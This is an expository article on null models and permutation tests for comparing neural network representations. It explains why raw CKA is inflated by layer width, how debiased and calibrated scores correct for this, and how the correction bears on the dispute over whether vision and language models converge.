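# Null models for comparing the internal representations of neural networks

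## Similarity scores and the null models they are tested against

A neural network passes its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through layers of units. Each unit responds to each input with a single number, called its activation. To measure how similar two networks are internally, researchers record their activations on the same inputs and use them to compute a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 may be remarkable, or it may be about what two unrelated networks of the same size would give. To find out, researchers use a null model, a procedure that generates the scores to expect if some stated relation between the two networks were absent.

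Several fields make such comparisons. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes neuroscientists who match a network's layers to brain recordings, and machine-learning researchers who ask whether a vision model organises pictures the way people do. Researchers can also compare two layers of the same network, or two of its checkpoints, which are copies of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved during or after training.

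### Why a unit-by-unit comparison fails

The representation of a network layer is a table X of the layer's activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of the layer's p units. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many similarity scores now in use, defines it the same way.

Correlating two such tables column by column is not a reliable way to compare them, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping the third and seventh units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, switches two columns of the table but doesn't change what the network computes. There is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random initial weights to have the same feature in the same column, and their tables may not even have the same number of columns. Matching each unit with its best partner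 in the other network helps only partly, since one network may represent with a single unit what the other spreads over several.

Rows are easier to match because both networks received the same inputs, so row 12 belongs to the same input in both tables. One can therefore compare inputs within each network first, then compare the results between networks. To compare inputs i and j, one multiplies rows i and j entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is large when the network responds to the two inputs strongly and in similar ways. The table of all these sums is the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ. It has n rows and n columns whatever the width of the layer, so layers with 64 and 4,096 units yield Gram matrices of the same size. Reordering the units does not change any of the sums.

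A unit that has a high activation on every input would make all inputs look alike, so researchers usually centre the table first, subtracting from each column its average over the inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write the same step as an operation on the Gram matrix: K̄ = HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of n² numbers:

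CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ · ‖L̄‖)

Here K̄ comes from the first network and L̄ from the second. The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up", and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With Gram matrices built from plain inner products, as above, this is linear CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, give an equivalent formula for tables X and Y with centred columns:

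linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator sums the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, so the units do not need to be matched one to one.

A case with four inputs and one unit per network is small enough to do by hand. Let the first network respond with x = (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second with y = (1, −1, 1, −1). Both average zero, so centring changes nothing. The Gram matrices are:

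```
xxᵀ =   1   1  -1  -1        yyᵀ =   1  -1   1  -1
        1   1  -1  -1               -1   1  -1   1
       -1  -1   1   1                1  -1   1  -1
       -1  -1   1   1               -1   1  -1   1
```

When x is compared with itself, each of the sixteen entries is multiplied by itself to give 1, so the numerator is 16. The norm of the matrix is √16 = 4, so CKA is 16 / (4 · 4) = 1. When x is compared with y, the two matrices agree in eight places, which contribute +1 each, and disagree in eight, which contribute −1 each, so the numerator and CKA are both 0. The first network separates the first two inputs from the last two, and the second separates the odd-numbered inputs from the even-numbered ones, so knowing an input's group in one network doesn't help predict its group in the other.

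Rotating or reflecting a representation does not change its linear CKA with another representation, because replacing X by XQ, where Q is a rotation or a reflection, gives the Gram matrix XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all activations by the same positive constant also leaves the score unchanged, since the numerator and denominator grow or shrink by the same factor. Stretching some directions more than others can change it. Suppose one network has two units with responses x and y, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and another network has units with responses x and 3y. Linear CKA between them is 10/√164, or about 0.78, even though the networks differ only in the scale of one unit.

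Some earlier researchers argued that scores should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo a change like this stretch by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank table into any other of the same shape. A score that ignores such maps would therefore give the same value for every full-rank table from, say, a layer of 2,000 units tested on 1,000 images.

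Their second argument is that gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce errors, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and that networks trained from different starting weights end up with similar high-variance directions. Linear CKA weights each direction by the variance it explains. The drawback is that a few dominant directions can decide the score. In the last hidden layer of the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues examined, the subspace that two networks shared had about ten dimensions, and the training data had ten classes.

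### Other scores in use

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each system, it builds a table of how dissimilar every pair of inputs is, then correlates the two systems' tables. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison gives exactly the linear CKA value when the distance tables are centred. In his example with three inputs, RSA without centring gives about 1/3, while CKA gives 0.

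Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and averages the correlations to get the score. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the plain CCA score, so the theorem above applies to it.

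Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between the two tables after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

Neighbour overlap (mKNN) finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and reports the average share that the two lists have in common. If each list holds ten neighbours and four appear in both, that input contributes 0.4. Klabunde and colleagues list a Jaccard version, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. In the same example, it gives 4/16, or 0.25, instead of 0.4. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other. Shi and colleagues point out that a nonlinear change that preserves the order of all distances leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can lower CKA.

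### The test that recommended CKA

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, starting each copy from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they then looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same position. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression, which predicts the activations of one layer from those of the other, identified it 45.4% of the time. Five scores based on CCA ranged from 1.4% to 15.1%. Picking at random from about ten layers would succeed roughly 10% of the time.

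The advantage was not universal. On Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every score they tried did reasonably well at the same task.

The test depended only on which score was largest, so if every CKA value had been 0.2 too high, the matching layers would still have scored highest. Many claims made with CKA, such as that two models are similar or that large models are more similar than small ones, also depend on what score unrelated networks would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that a raw score cannot be interpreted without such a baseline. Standard CKA between unrelated networks does not average zero, and its chance level rises with the width of the layers.

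### Null hypotheses and p-values

A null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test can reject, usually that some effect is absent. Gröger and colleagues' null hypothesis is that two representations have no relationship beyond what their individual properties would produce. Testing it requires knowing what scores to expect if it were true.

Shuffling supplies them. The idea goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. As *Permutation inference for the general linear model* recounts, he tested a difference between two averages by reshuffling the observations and counting how often the reshuffled difference exceeded the real one. For networks, the procedure runs as follows. Compute the score. Hold the first network's table fixed, put the rows of the second in random order, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. Then

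p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct.

The four-input example shows why even a perfect score can be very weak evidence. CKA between x and itself is 1, the highest possible score. Of the 24 orderings of the inputs, four leave x unchanged and another four turn it into −x, which has the same Gram matrix. So 8 of the 24 orderings give a CKA of 1, and the exact p-value is 1/3.

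The extra 1 in the formula counts the observed ordering, which is one of the possible orderings. Leaving it out makes p-values too small by about one over the number of shuffles, according to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), and lets software return a p-value of exactly zero, which a complete enumeration could not produce. With 200 shuffles, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states that, without ties, the formula is exact if the random orderings are all distinct and exclude the observed one, and that it is conservative if the orderings are drawn independently, so that repeats can occur.

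If we call a pair related whenever p is at most 0.05, the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that we wrongly call related. The shuffling procedure keeps this rate at or below 5%. Gröger and colleagues checked this on pairs of independently generated random tables, using 200 shuffles per pair, and the rate stayed within that limit across the sizes they tried.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis holds, the shuffled data must be as probable as the observed data. Photographs drawn independently from a large collection meet this condition, but successive video frames do not, because activations drift slowly from one frame to the next. Two slow drifts can line up by accident, and a full shuffle will hardly ever reproduce that alignment because it breaks up the drift. The shuffled scores are then too low, which makes the real score look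 too impressive. Brain imaging has the same problem with scans taken seconds apart. The method in *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* avoids it by leaving the scans in order and shuffling the task labels instead, and only within a single recording run. Gröger and colleagues likewise caution that when inputs come in groups, their own procedure needs restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping.

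People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, finds errors even among people with advanced statistical training. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain the common mistakes, several of which apply directly to network comparisons. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. A large p-value does not show that two networks are unrelated, since a test on few inputs can miss a real relation. A small p-value does not show that they are very similar either, because with enough inputs even a faint resemblance will pass the test. The size of the score should therefore be reported with the p-value.

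*Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* points out that a significant permutation test shows that exchangeability fails, but not why. Of the test's limits, this one matters most for choosing a null model. For example, two networks might have nothing in common except that both respond to the brightness of a photograph. If the rows of one are shuffled, bright photographs no longer line up with bright photographs, so the score drops. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, but it does not show that training produced the resemblance, that the networks recognise the same objects, or that either network uses brightness in its output. Each of those claims needs a null model that removes something other than the matching between rows.

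### What can be shuffled or replaced

The table sets out the main candidates. Its last column follows from the formula for CKA.

| What is shuffled or replaced | What the operation keeps | What it destroys | Effect on CKA between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of inputs (the rows of one representation) | Each network's activations, and all distances between them | The match between the two networks' inputs | Moves to its chance level if the networks were related |
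| Training labels, followed by fresh training | Architecture, training inputs, how often each label occurs | The link between an input and its correct label | Changes by an amount that only retraining can reveal |
| Labels of a probe (a small classifier fitted to a layer's activations) | Both representations, the type of probe, how often each label occurs | The link between activations and the property that the probe should read out | None |
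| Weights (random values in place of trained ones) | Architecture and evaluation inputs | Everything the network learned | Changes by an amount that depends on architecture and inputs |
| Hidden units (the columns of one representation) | The Gram matrix, and with it all distances between inputs | The match between individual units | None |
| Names of models (which network belongs to which group) | Every network and every pairwise score | The link between a network and its group | None for any single pair; differences between group averages change |

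Because CKA was built to ignore the order of hidden units, shuffling them cannot serve as a null model for it. The same shuffle is suitable for testing a claim that unit 40 in one network corresponds to unit 40 in the other.

An untrained network still preserves some of the structure of its input images, so replacing trained weights with untrained ones tests what training added beyond the effects of the architecture and the images. Kornblith and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 and others on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. The early layers of the two groups were similar to each other and much less similar to those of untrained networks.

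Shuffling model labels requires a collection of networks. Suppose a researcher trains twenty, half on one task and half on another, and finds higher CKA within the two groups than between them. Randomly reassigning the task labels shows how large a gap to expect if the task made no difference. Because the test shuffles the labels of whole networks, the number of networks limits it, however many inputs each one has processed.

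The rows on labels cause the most confusion. Both formulas for CKA use only the two networks' activations, so shuffling the class labels of the evaluation set does not change the score. If someone shuffles the labels a thousand times, all 1,000 shuffled scores tie with the real one, and the p-value is (1 + 1,000) / 1,001 = 1, whether or not the networks are similar.

The same shuffle is a proper control for a probe. A probe has to learn the link between activations and labels, so if it scores just as well on shuffled labels, its accuracy is no evidence that the layer encodes the property. Brain imaging studies routinely use this control. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes permuting class labels to check whether a classifier could have distinguished two experimental conditions by chance.

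Shuffling the *training* labels can change CKA, because it produces a different network, trained on targets that it can only memorise. This does not establish that such a network is a sound control. Gröger and colleagues describe their pairing shuffle as a "relabeling of correspondences", although it moves no class labels, and task names are labels too. "Label permutation" can therefore refer to an operation on the evaluation set, a probe, the training data, the pairing of inputs or a collection of models. Readers can learn little from a result reported under that name unless they know which labels were shuffled and whether this happened before or after training.

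## Shuffling which inputs are paired

A pairing shuffle randomly reorders the rows of one network's table and leaves the other table unchanged. After the shuffle, CKA settles at a positive value rather than near zero, and this value can be close to 1 for wide layers tested on few inputs.

### Why unrelated representations get a positive CKA

The numerator of linear CKA sums the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. On a finite set of inputs, two unrelated units almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. One pair might have a correlation of 0.03 and the next −0.03, but squaring makes both positive, so these chance correlations add up instead of cancelling out.

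Gröger and colleagues calculate how large the sum becomes. If all units vary independently with variance 1 and there are m inputs, the squared covariance between a unit of one network and a unit of the other averages 1/(m − 1). Two layers of 1,000 units have a million such pairs, so with 1,001 inputs the squared covariances add up to about 1,000. For normally distributed activations, the denominator of CKA is about 2,000 by a similar calculation. Two unrelated representations therefore have a CKA of about 0.5.

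The Gram matrices show the same effect in terms of the inputs. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself, which is never negative and is usually large. Shuffling the inputs moves diagonal entries only to other places on the diagonal, so the large positive entries in one matrix still line up with large positive entries in the other.

### The exact average over all shuffles

We can also use the diagonals to calculate the exact average of CKA over all possible orderings. Let K̄ and L̄ be the two centred Gram matrices, and let T_K and T_L be their traces (the sums of their diagonal entries). Across the orderings, each diagonal entry of K̄ is multiplied by each diagonal entry of L̄ equally often, so the diagonals contribute T_K·T_L/m to the numerator on average.

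Centring makes all the entries of a Gram matrix add up to zero, so the entries off the diagonal must add up to −T_K in one matrix and −T_L in the other. There are m(m − 1) places off the diagonal, and they contribute (−T_K)(−T_L)/(m(m − 1)) on average, which is also positive. The two contributions add up to T_K·T_L/(m − 1). A shuffle does not change the denominator of CKA, so dividing by it gives

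average CKA after a pairing shuffle = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (m − 1)

Here PR is the participation ratio of a representation, the squared trace of its centred Gram matrix divided by that matrix's squared Frobenius norm. It measures the effective number of directions in which the representation varies. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the participation ratio is 10. If one direction has variance 9 and nine others have variance 1 each, the ratio is 18²/(81 + 9) = 3.6, although the representation varies in ten directions.

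The formula requires no assumption about how the activations are distributed, because it only averages over the orderings of two given tables. In the four-input example from the previous section, the representation x = (1, 1, −1, −1) has a trace of 4 and a squared norm of 16, so its participation ratio is 1 and the formula gives an average CKA of 1/3. Counting gives the same average, since 8 of the 24 orderings have a CKA of 1 and the other 16 have a CKA of 0. Because a third of all orderings reach the maximum, no result on these inputs can be significant at the 5% level.

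In a more realistic case with 1,025 inputs and a participation ratio of 200 in both networks, the average CKA under random pairing is 200/1,024, or about 0.195. A reported CKA of 0.2 between two such layers would therefore be almost exactly what chance produces. With a participation ratio of 20 in both, chance would give about 0.02, and a CKA of 0.2 would be ten times that.

Width affects the chance level through the participation ratio. A table of independent random numbers with m rows and d columns has a participation ratio of about md/(m + d), so two such tables have an average CKA of about d/(m + d), which approaches 1 as the tables get wider. In real layers many units are correlated, which keeps the participation ratio below that of random numbers, but wider layers still tend to have a higher chance level. Gröger and colleagues checked this on two families of pretrained vision models,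 DINOv2 and AugReg, using the same 1,024 images for every model. Models within a family differed only in width. The upper end of the shuffled scores rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

The inflation persists when two networks share structure. Gröger and colleagues consider pairs of random tables in which a fixed fraction of the variance comes from a common source. If that fraction is half, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. But if the number of inputs stays fixed while the tables get wider, the measured CKA approaches 1. With enough columns, the rows for different inputs become nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so all such tables have almost the same Gram matrix.

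### What statisticians already knew

Linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976 to compare two sets of measurements on the same individuals. Shi and colleagues state the formula above for neural networks and credit it to work on the RV coefficient from 1995 and 2008.

Josse, Pagès and Husson (2008), in *Testing the significance of the RV coefficient*, point out that the coefficient's value alone cannot show whether two sets of variables are significantly related. Asymptotic tests, which rely on very large samples, fail in many situations, so they favour permutation tests, whose main drawback is computing time. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) says that listing every ordering takes a lot of computing time above 15 observations, which already have about 1.3 trillion orderings. It also notes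 that the coefficient is high under the null hypothesis when samples are few and the data have many dimensions. Both conditions hold when a wide layer is tested on a modest set of images.

To save computing time, one can use formulas instead of shuffling. The formulas give the mean, variance and skewness that the shuffled scores would have, and one reads the p-value from a smooth curve fitted to those three values. The R function *coeffRV*, described by Josse and Husson, works this way. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) derives the first four moments of a different null distribution, which averages over random rotations of one dataset relative to the other and gives different results from shuffling. The rotation method is meant for data in which observations carry different weights. Shuffling is unsuitable for such data because observations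 with lower weights tend to be more scattered, so they are not exchangeable with those with higher weights.

### Neighbour overlap and debiased CKA

The chance level of neighbour overlap is much easier to control. After a shuffle, an input's k neighbours in the second network are in effect a random draw from the other m − 1 inputs, so each has a probability of k/(m − 1) of also being on the first network's list. The average overlap is therefore k/(m − 1), whatever the width or participation ratio. Gröger and colleagues note that researchers can keep k the same across a study, whereas the architecture fixes the width.

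Debiased CKA takes the other approach and removes the source of the inflation. It sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero, so that no input is compared with itself, and then centres the remaining entries with a slightly different formula:

ã_ij = a_ij − r_i/(m − 2) − r_j/(m − 2) + s/((m − 1)(m − 2))

Here r_i is the sum of row i after the diagonal is set to zero, and s is the sum of all entries. The diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting matrices, and it can be negative. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over all pairing shuffles is exactly zero and its variance is 2/(m(m − 3)).

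One can again check this by hand with four inputs. Debiased CKA between x and a shuffled copy of itself is 1 for the same 8 orderings as before and −1/2 for the other 16. The average is (8 − 8)/24 = 0, and the variance is (8 · 1 + 16 · 1/4)/24 = 1/2, which matches 2/(4 · 1). Debiasing makes the average 0, but a score of 1 still occurs in a third of all orderings, so its p-value is still 1/3. One still needs to know the spread to judge a particular score.

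| Score | Average after a pairing shuffle | Example with 1,025 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | √(PR_A · PR_B)/(m − 1) | 0.195 if both participation ratios are 200 |
| Neighbour overlap | k/(m − 1) | 0.0098 if k = 10 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 |

At this size, a neighbour overlap of 0.05 is about five times its chance level, while a CKA of 0.2 is barely above the chance level for CKA. A debiased CKA of 0.01 is seven standard deviations above chance, so it would count as highly significant, but the similarity is still very weak.

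### Calibrating one pair of layers

For many scores nobody has derived a chance level or a debiased version. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that works for any score with a known maximum. For one pair of layers, chosen in advance, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the real score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table K times and compute the score each time.
3. Compute the p-value from the previous section, which counts the real ordering as one of the K + 1.
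4. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. For a significance level α, the threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up.
5. Report the calibrated score, which is (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s is above τ and 0 otherwise.

With K = 200 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order, so at most ten scores can lie above it. If the real score is one of them, its p-value is at most 10/201, just under 0.05. A positive calibrated score therefore always comes with a significant p-value.

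Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a wider pair has a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.50. The first pair gets a calibrated score of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the second gets 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The wider pair has the higher raw score, but less of it is above chance. A raw score of 1 stays at 1 after calibration as long as the threshold is below 1.

The calibrated score depends on α, since a stricter level raises the threshold and lowers the score. Gröger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the p-value alongside it. They also tried three other corrections. Subtracting the average shuffled score from the raw score worked, and so did dividing the result by the difference between the maximum possible score and that average. For CKA, the second correction needs no shuffling because the exact average is known. In the example with an average of 0.195, a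 raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.405/0.805, or about 0.50. The third, which expresses the score in standard deviations above the average, was less reliable because the shuffled scores can be skewed.

Computing time, which troubled statisticians in 2008, is no longer much of an obstacle. A shuffle only rearranges the entries of a Gram matrix, so researchers can build both matrices once and reuse them. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles add about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap, on a graphics card from 2017. In their tests, the threshold became stable after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200, so they recommend at least 200. A researcher who searches many pairs of layers and reports the highest score must repeat the search for each shuffle, which becomes important in the dispute over vision and language models.

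### Tests with a known answer

To check the procedure, Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of random tables, some unrelated and some with a planted signal. They used 128 to 4,096 inputs, 128 to 2,048 columns, 200 shuffles per pair and a significance level of 0.05. For unrelated tables, the approximation d/(m + d) gives a chance CKA of about 0.03 with 4,096 inputs and 128 columns, and about 0.94 with 128 inputs and 2,048 columns.

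The raw CKA scores of unrelated tables rose with the ratio of columns to inputs, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The pattern was the same for distributions with more extreme values than the normal distribution. RSA, computed as a rank correlation over pairs of different inputs, had a chance level near zero even before calibration.

The false-positive rate stayed within its 5% limit, but a test that never finds anything would also achieve this. The experiments therefore measured power too, the share of related pairs that the test detects. Power rose quickly as the planted signal became stronger. Signals spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals in a single direction. When noise completely hid the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores were close to zero.

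These tests show that the method works as intended when its assumptions hold. The rows of the random tables were independent by construction, so they were exchangeable. The tests cannot show how often the method goes wrong on real inputs that come in groups or in a sequence.

For CKA, calibration and debiasing gave very similar results with and without a planted signal. This is expected because calibration uses shuffling to estimate inflation that comes mostly from the diagonal, and debiasing removes the diagonal by formula.

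### Brain recordings

The problem is most severe in neuroscience, because a brain scan yields many measurements per image and experiments can only show a limited number of images. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) examined how this affects comparisons between brains and image classifiers.

They first compared tables of random numbers, pairing a fixed table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with tables of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The approximation they quote for random tables gives an ordinary CKA of about 0.07 at 10 columns and 0.71 at 250,000, which is roughly the limit while the first table has 1,024 columns. CKA approaches its maximum of 1 only if both tables have far more columns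 than rows, so they overstate the effect in this set-up when they describe ordinary CKA as being driven to its maximum.

The same approximation shows why comparing brain regions by raw CKA is risky. In the functional MRI data that Murphy and colleagues used, the primary visual cortex had an average of 997 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) across three participants, and a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. Each participant viewed 720 images. If the recordings were pure noise, CKA with a very wide network layer would be about 0.76 for the primary visual cortex and 0.37 for the face-selective region. A researcher could easily conclude that the layer resembles early vision more than face processing, even though the difference comes entirely from the number of voxels.

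In their main experiment, Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with functional MRI data and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. They computed the scores with the recordings in the correct order, shuffled, and replaced with random numbers.

Ordinary CKA scored the correct order only slightly higher than the shuffled order for functional MRI, and scored the two equally for MEG. Debiased CKA was near zero for the shuffled recordings and the random numbers, and slightly positive for functional MRI in the correct order. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas correspond best to early network layers and later areas to later layers. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the images, the scores for the primary visual cortex fell gradually. Shuffling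 made no difference for a scene-selective region that had initially shown no alignment.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA has two components, one that responds to the images and one that responds to the general structure of brain data, such as what a typical scan looks like. The exact average offers a simpler explanation of the second component. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, so brain recordings have a lower participation ratio and a lower chance level than a table of random numbers of the same size. Shuffled recordings should therefore score differently from random numbers, as they did, even if CKA has no special sensitivity to brain data.

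Debiased CKA found no alignment for MEG, but Murphy and colleagues expect that more data or better noise removal could reveal a relation.

### When only some units are recorded

Even where debiased CKA found alignment, the values were small, and Murphy and colleagues suspect that 720 images were too few. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause, which more images would not fix. Debiased CKA corrects for having only a sample of the possible inputs but not for having only a sample of the units, and a brain recording captures a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region.

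The problem lies in the denominator, which compares each set of units with itself. Every recorded unit matches itself perfectly, and this inflates the denominator in the same way that the match of each input with itself inflates ordinary CKA. The score comes out too low as a result. Chun and colleagues calculate that, on average,

debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ_A − 1)/Q_A) · (1 + (γ_B − 1)/Q_B))

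where Q is the number of recorded units and γ is the participation ratio that the whole population would have with unlimited inputs. If both populations have a participation ratio of 300 and one records 200 units from each, a true CKA of 1 shows up as about 0.40.

Their own estimator also leaves out each unit's match with itself. They tested it on recordings from electrodes in the visual cortex of two monkeys, comparing two separate sets of electrodes from the same region of the same animal. They reasoned that the correct answer was 1, since both sets sample the same population. The existing estimators fell well short of 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. When they compared the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for the primary visual cortex, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal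 cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects.

As the formula shows, debiased CKA still depends on the number of units whenever the real similarity is not zero. Chun and colleagues criticise Murphy and colleagues for concluding otherwise from the fact that debiased CKA gives zero for unrelated random tables of any width. Debiased CKA therefore reliably shows whether two systems are related at all, but comparing two positive values can still mislead if the researcher sampled different numbers of units.

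Gröger and colleagues tested the newer estimator and were less impressed. With a planted signal, it stayed near its maximum at every width, well above both debiased and calibrated CKA, and for unrelated tables it varied widely around zero. The high values may arise because the estimator measures something different. Both tables contained the same signal plus separate noise in each unit. An estimator that leaves out each unit's match with itself also leaves out most of that noise, so it measures how well the signals agree, and they agreed perfectly.

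Researchers can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, so there is no larger population to estimate. The correction matters when the other system is a brain, or when researchers save only a sample of a large model's activations.

### What a rejection establishes

If a pairing shuffle gives a small p-value and the inputs are exchangeable, the two networks respond to the same inputs in a related way. The test does not show why. The networks may share only a response to brightness, as in the earlier example, and the relation may not even come from training.

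Networks with random weights illustrate this possibility, and Gröger and colleagues seem to contradict Chun and colleagues about them. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, and they conclude that sharing inputs is not enough to produce calibrated similarity. Chun and colleagues also feed the same random inputs to two layers with independent random weights, but they count this pair as perfectly aligned, with a true CKA of 1. They reason that a layer with enough random linear units preserves all the distances between its inputs, so these distances must match across two such layers.

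Two layers that have learned nothing can pass or fail this test, depending on how many dimensions the inputs have compared with the number of units. In the example of Chun and colleagues, the inputs have 300 dimensions and each layer has 200 units, so the expected debiased CKA is the 0.40 calculated above. With 200 inputs, shuffled scores would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.007, and the pair would pass easily. If the inputs had 100,000 dimensions, each layer would pick up a different small part of them, and the expected score would drop to about 0.002, too small for the test to detect.

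## The dispute over whether vision and language models converge

A pairing shuffle can show that two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the more ambitious claim that networks become more alike as they improve, even if one learns only from pictures and the other only from text. Under this hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's view that the objects people perceive are shadows of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is right, it may matter little in the long run whether a model learns from text or from images.

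### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The vision model processed the image and the language model processed the caption, so each image-caption pair counted as one input. They computed neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest value. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher overlap with vision models.

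The evidence from CKA was weaker. As Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave*, Huh and colleagues found only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with it. Shi and colleagues note that, in the idealised form of the hypothesis, two fully converged models agree on the distance between every pair of inputs. The CKA result matters because CKA depends on all of those distances, while neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest.

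### Why the best layer pair looks better in deeper models

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 pairs, and models with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of 3,200 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288.

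Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum exceeds the chance level by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ describes the spread of the chance scores. The bound also holds when the scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, as they usually are. Because of the logarithm, the maximum grows slowly with M. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 288 scores would lie nearly 3 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 3,200 about 3.5.

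For debiased CKA with 1,024 inputs, 3.5 standard deviations come to only 0.005. Ordinary CKA has a more serious problem because its chance level rises with the participation ratio and so differs from layer to layer. A deeper model has more layers, and one of them may have a much higher chance level than the rest, which the search will tend to pick if the models are unrelated.

### One shuffle for all layers

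Calibrating a single pair of layers does not account for this search. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate the maximum itself:

1. Compute the score between every layer of model A and every layer of model B, and keep the highest.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to every layer of model B.
3. Recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, then work out the p-value, threshold and calibrated score from the K + 1 maxima, in the same way as for a single pair.

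All layers need the same shuffle because a network's layers depend on each other. Adjacent layers often have similar activations, so their scores rise and fall together. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy this dependence, and the shuffled maxima would no longer be comparable to the real maximum. A common shuffle leaves model B intact and changes only how its inputs are matched with model A's. Statisticians have used this method, known as maxT, since at least 1993.

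Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest calibrated score can inflate the result. An unrelated pair has about a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold, so about 14 of 288 unrelated pairs would do so on average, and if any did, the highest score would come from one of them. Gröger and colleagues compared this method with calibrating the maximum itself, using pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of random numbers. The best raw CKA rose with the number of layers, and calibrating each pair separately still left some inflation. When they calibrated the maximum, the scores did not depend on depth.

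### The CKA trend after calibration

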